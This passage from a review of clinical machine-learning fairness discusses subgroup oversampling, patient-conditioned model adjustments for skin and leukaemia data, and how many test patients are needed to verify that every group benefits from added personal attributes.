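But recall also rises if a model predicts death more often. Copying only the deaths in one group makes its members look more likely to die, so a model trained on those copies has an advantage on this measure even if it ranks the group's patients no better. In the breast cancer model for Asian patients, two codes for race became the fifth and sixth most important features, as one would expect if the model had learned to raise the predicted risk of Asian patients as a group. Afrose and colleagues recalibrated the predictions on all patients together, which would not correct an inflated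 risk in a small group. For patients under 30, the average of the recall for deaths and the recall for survivors fell.

These models are also not fully separate. The researchers got similar results when they used weights instead of copies, so the method is a form of reweighting that starts from the whole population. A model trained only on a small group's own patients did worse than the original on almost every measure. The other two studies found the same.

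### Models that adjust to each patient

Recent methods replace a fixed list of groups with adjustments that depend on a patient's characteristics. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, start with a pretrained image model and keep its parameters fixed. A second, smaller network takes attributes such as age, sex or skin type and produces small changes to those parameters:

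parameters for this patient = shared parameters + adjustment(attributes)

Because the network receives age as a number, it can use what it learns from patients aged 70 and 80 in its predictions for a patient aged 75.

Xu and colleagues' method raised the F1 score on the Fitzpatrick 17k skin images by 3.5% for light skin and 4.9% for dark skin. On PAD-UFES-20, a smaller skin collection with up to 26 attributes per case, it scored 0.644, compared with 0.600 for the best competing method. Two other methods that also used patients' attributes scored 0.598 and 0.594, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the gain. But Xu and colleagues averaged three runs and gave no confidence intervals, and many of the disease labels in Fitzpatrick 17k are wrong.

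Their most useful experiment varied how freely the second network could adjust the first. Without any adjustment, the model scored 0.502 on Fitzpatrick 17k. An unrestricted version, with 184 million parameters, scored 0.492, while a restricted version with 2.5 million parameters scored 0.538. As with partial pooling, personalization helped only when the method limited how far each patient's model could move from the shared one.

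Rose, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Cancer Models under Data Scarcity via Parameter Decomposition*, apply the same principle to individual patients with leukaemia. They split the rate at which chemotherapy kills cancer cells into a shared part and a personal part, and penalize the square of the personal part. On simulated patient records, the method recovered the course of the disease with low error, even from a small part of each record. But the simulation used the same equation as the fitted model and took measurements at regular intervals. Real patients have irregular measurements and may not follow the equation.

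### Gains that are too small to verify

Adding a personal characteristic to a model can improve its average accuracy and still harm some groups. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) cite a sleep apnoea model in which including age and sex improved the overall results but led to more errors for older women and younger men. They prove that developers sometimes cannot check whether every group benefits from the added information.

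They consider a test that must distinguish two situations: at least one group gains nothing, or every group gains at least some amount ε. The test's error is the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates, so guessing gives 50%. For yes-or-no predictions and groups of equal size, keeping the error to 25% requires at least

log(1 + number of groups) / log(1 + ε²)

patients in each group. The number of groups doubles with every yes-or-no characteristic that the developer adds.

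| Characteristics | Groups | Patients per group, to detect a gain of 1 percentage point | Patients per group, to detect a gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11,000 | 440 |
| 2 | 4 | 16,100 | 645 |
| 3 | 8 | 22,000 | 880 |

With three characteristics, a developer would need at least 176,000 test patients to verify a gain of one point in every group, and even that many might not be enough. The formula assumes the worst case, in which exactly one of the two models is right about every patient. The comparison is less noisy if the models usually agree, so when exactly one is right for only a tenth of patients, the formula gives about a tenth as many test patients.

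Cornelis and colleagues also tried adding age and race to a model that predicted whether patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Among 13,337 test patients, the overall error rate fell by 0.26 percentage points. It fell for both groups of White patients but rose for both groups of non-White patients, including by 2.16 points among the 696 aged 18 to 45. Any test of whether every group benefited, with a minimum gain of 0.2 points, would have an error of at least 40%. Cornelis and colleagues expect a developer in this position to keep the model without age and race.

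The outlook was better when the model predicted the length of stay itself. The squared error fell in all four groups, and the lower limit on the test's error was below 5%. Comparing predicted and actual stays shows how far each prediction missed, which gives more information per patient than a right-or-wrong score and makes a small gain easier to detect.
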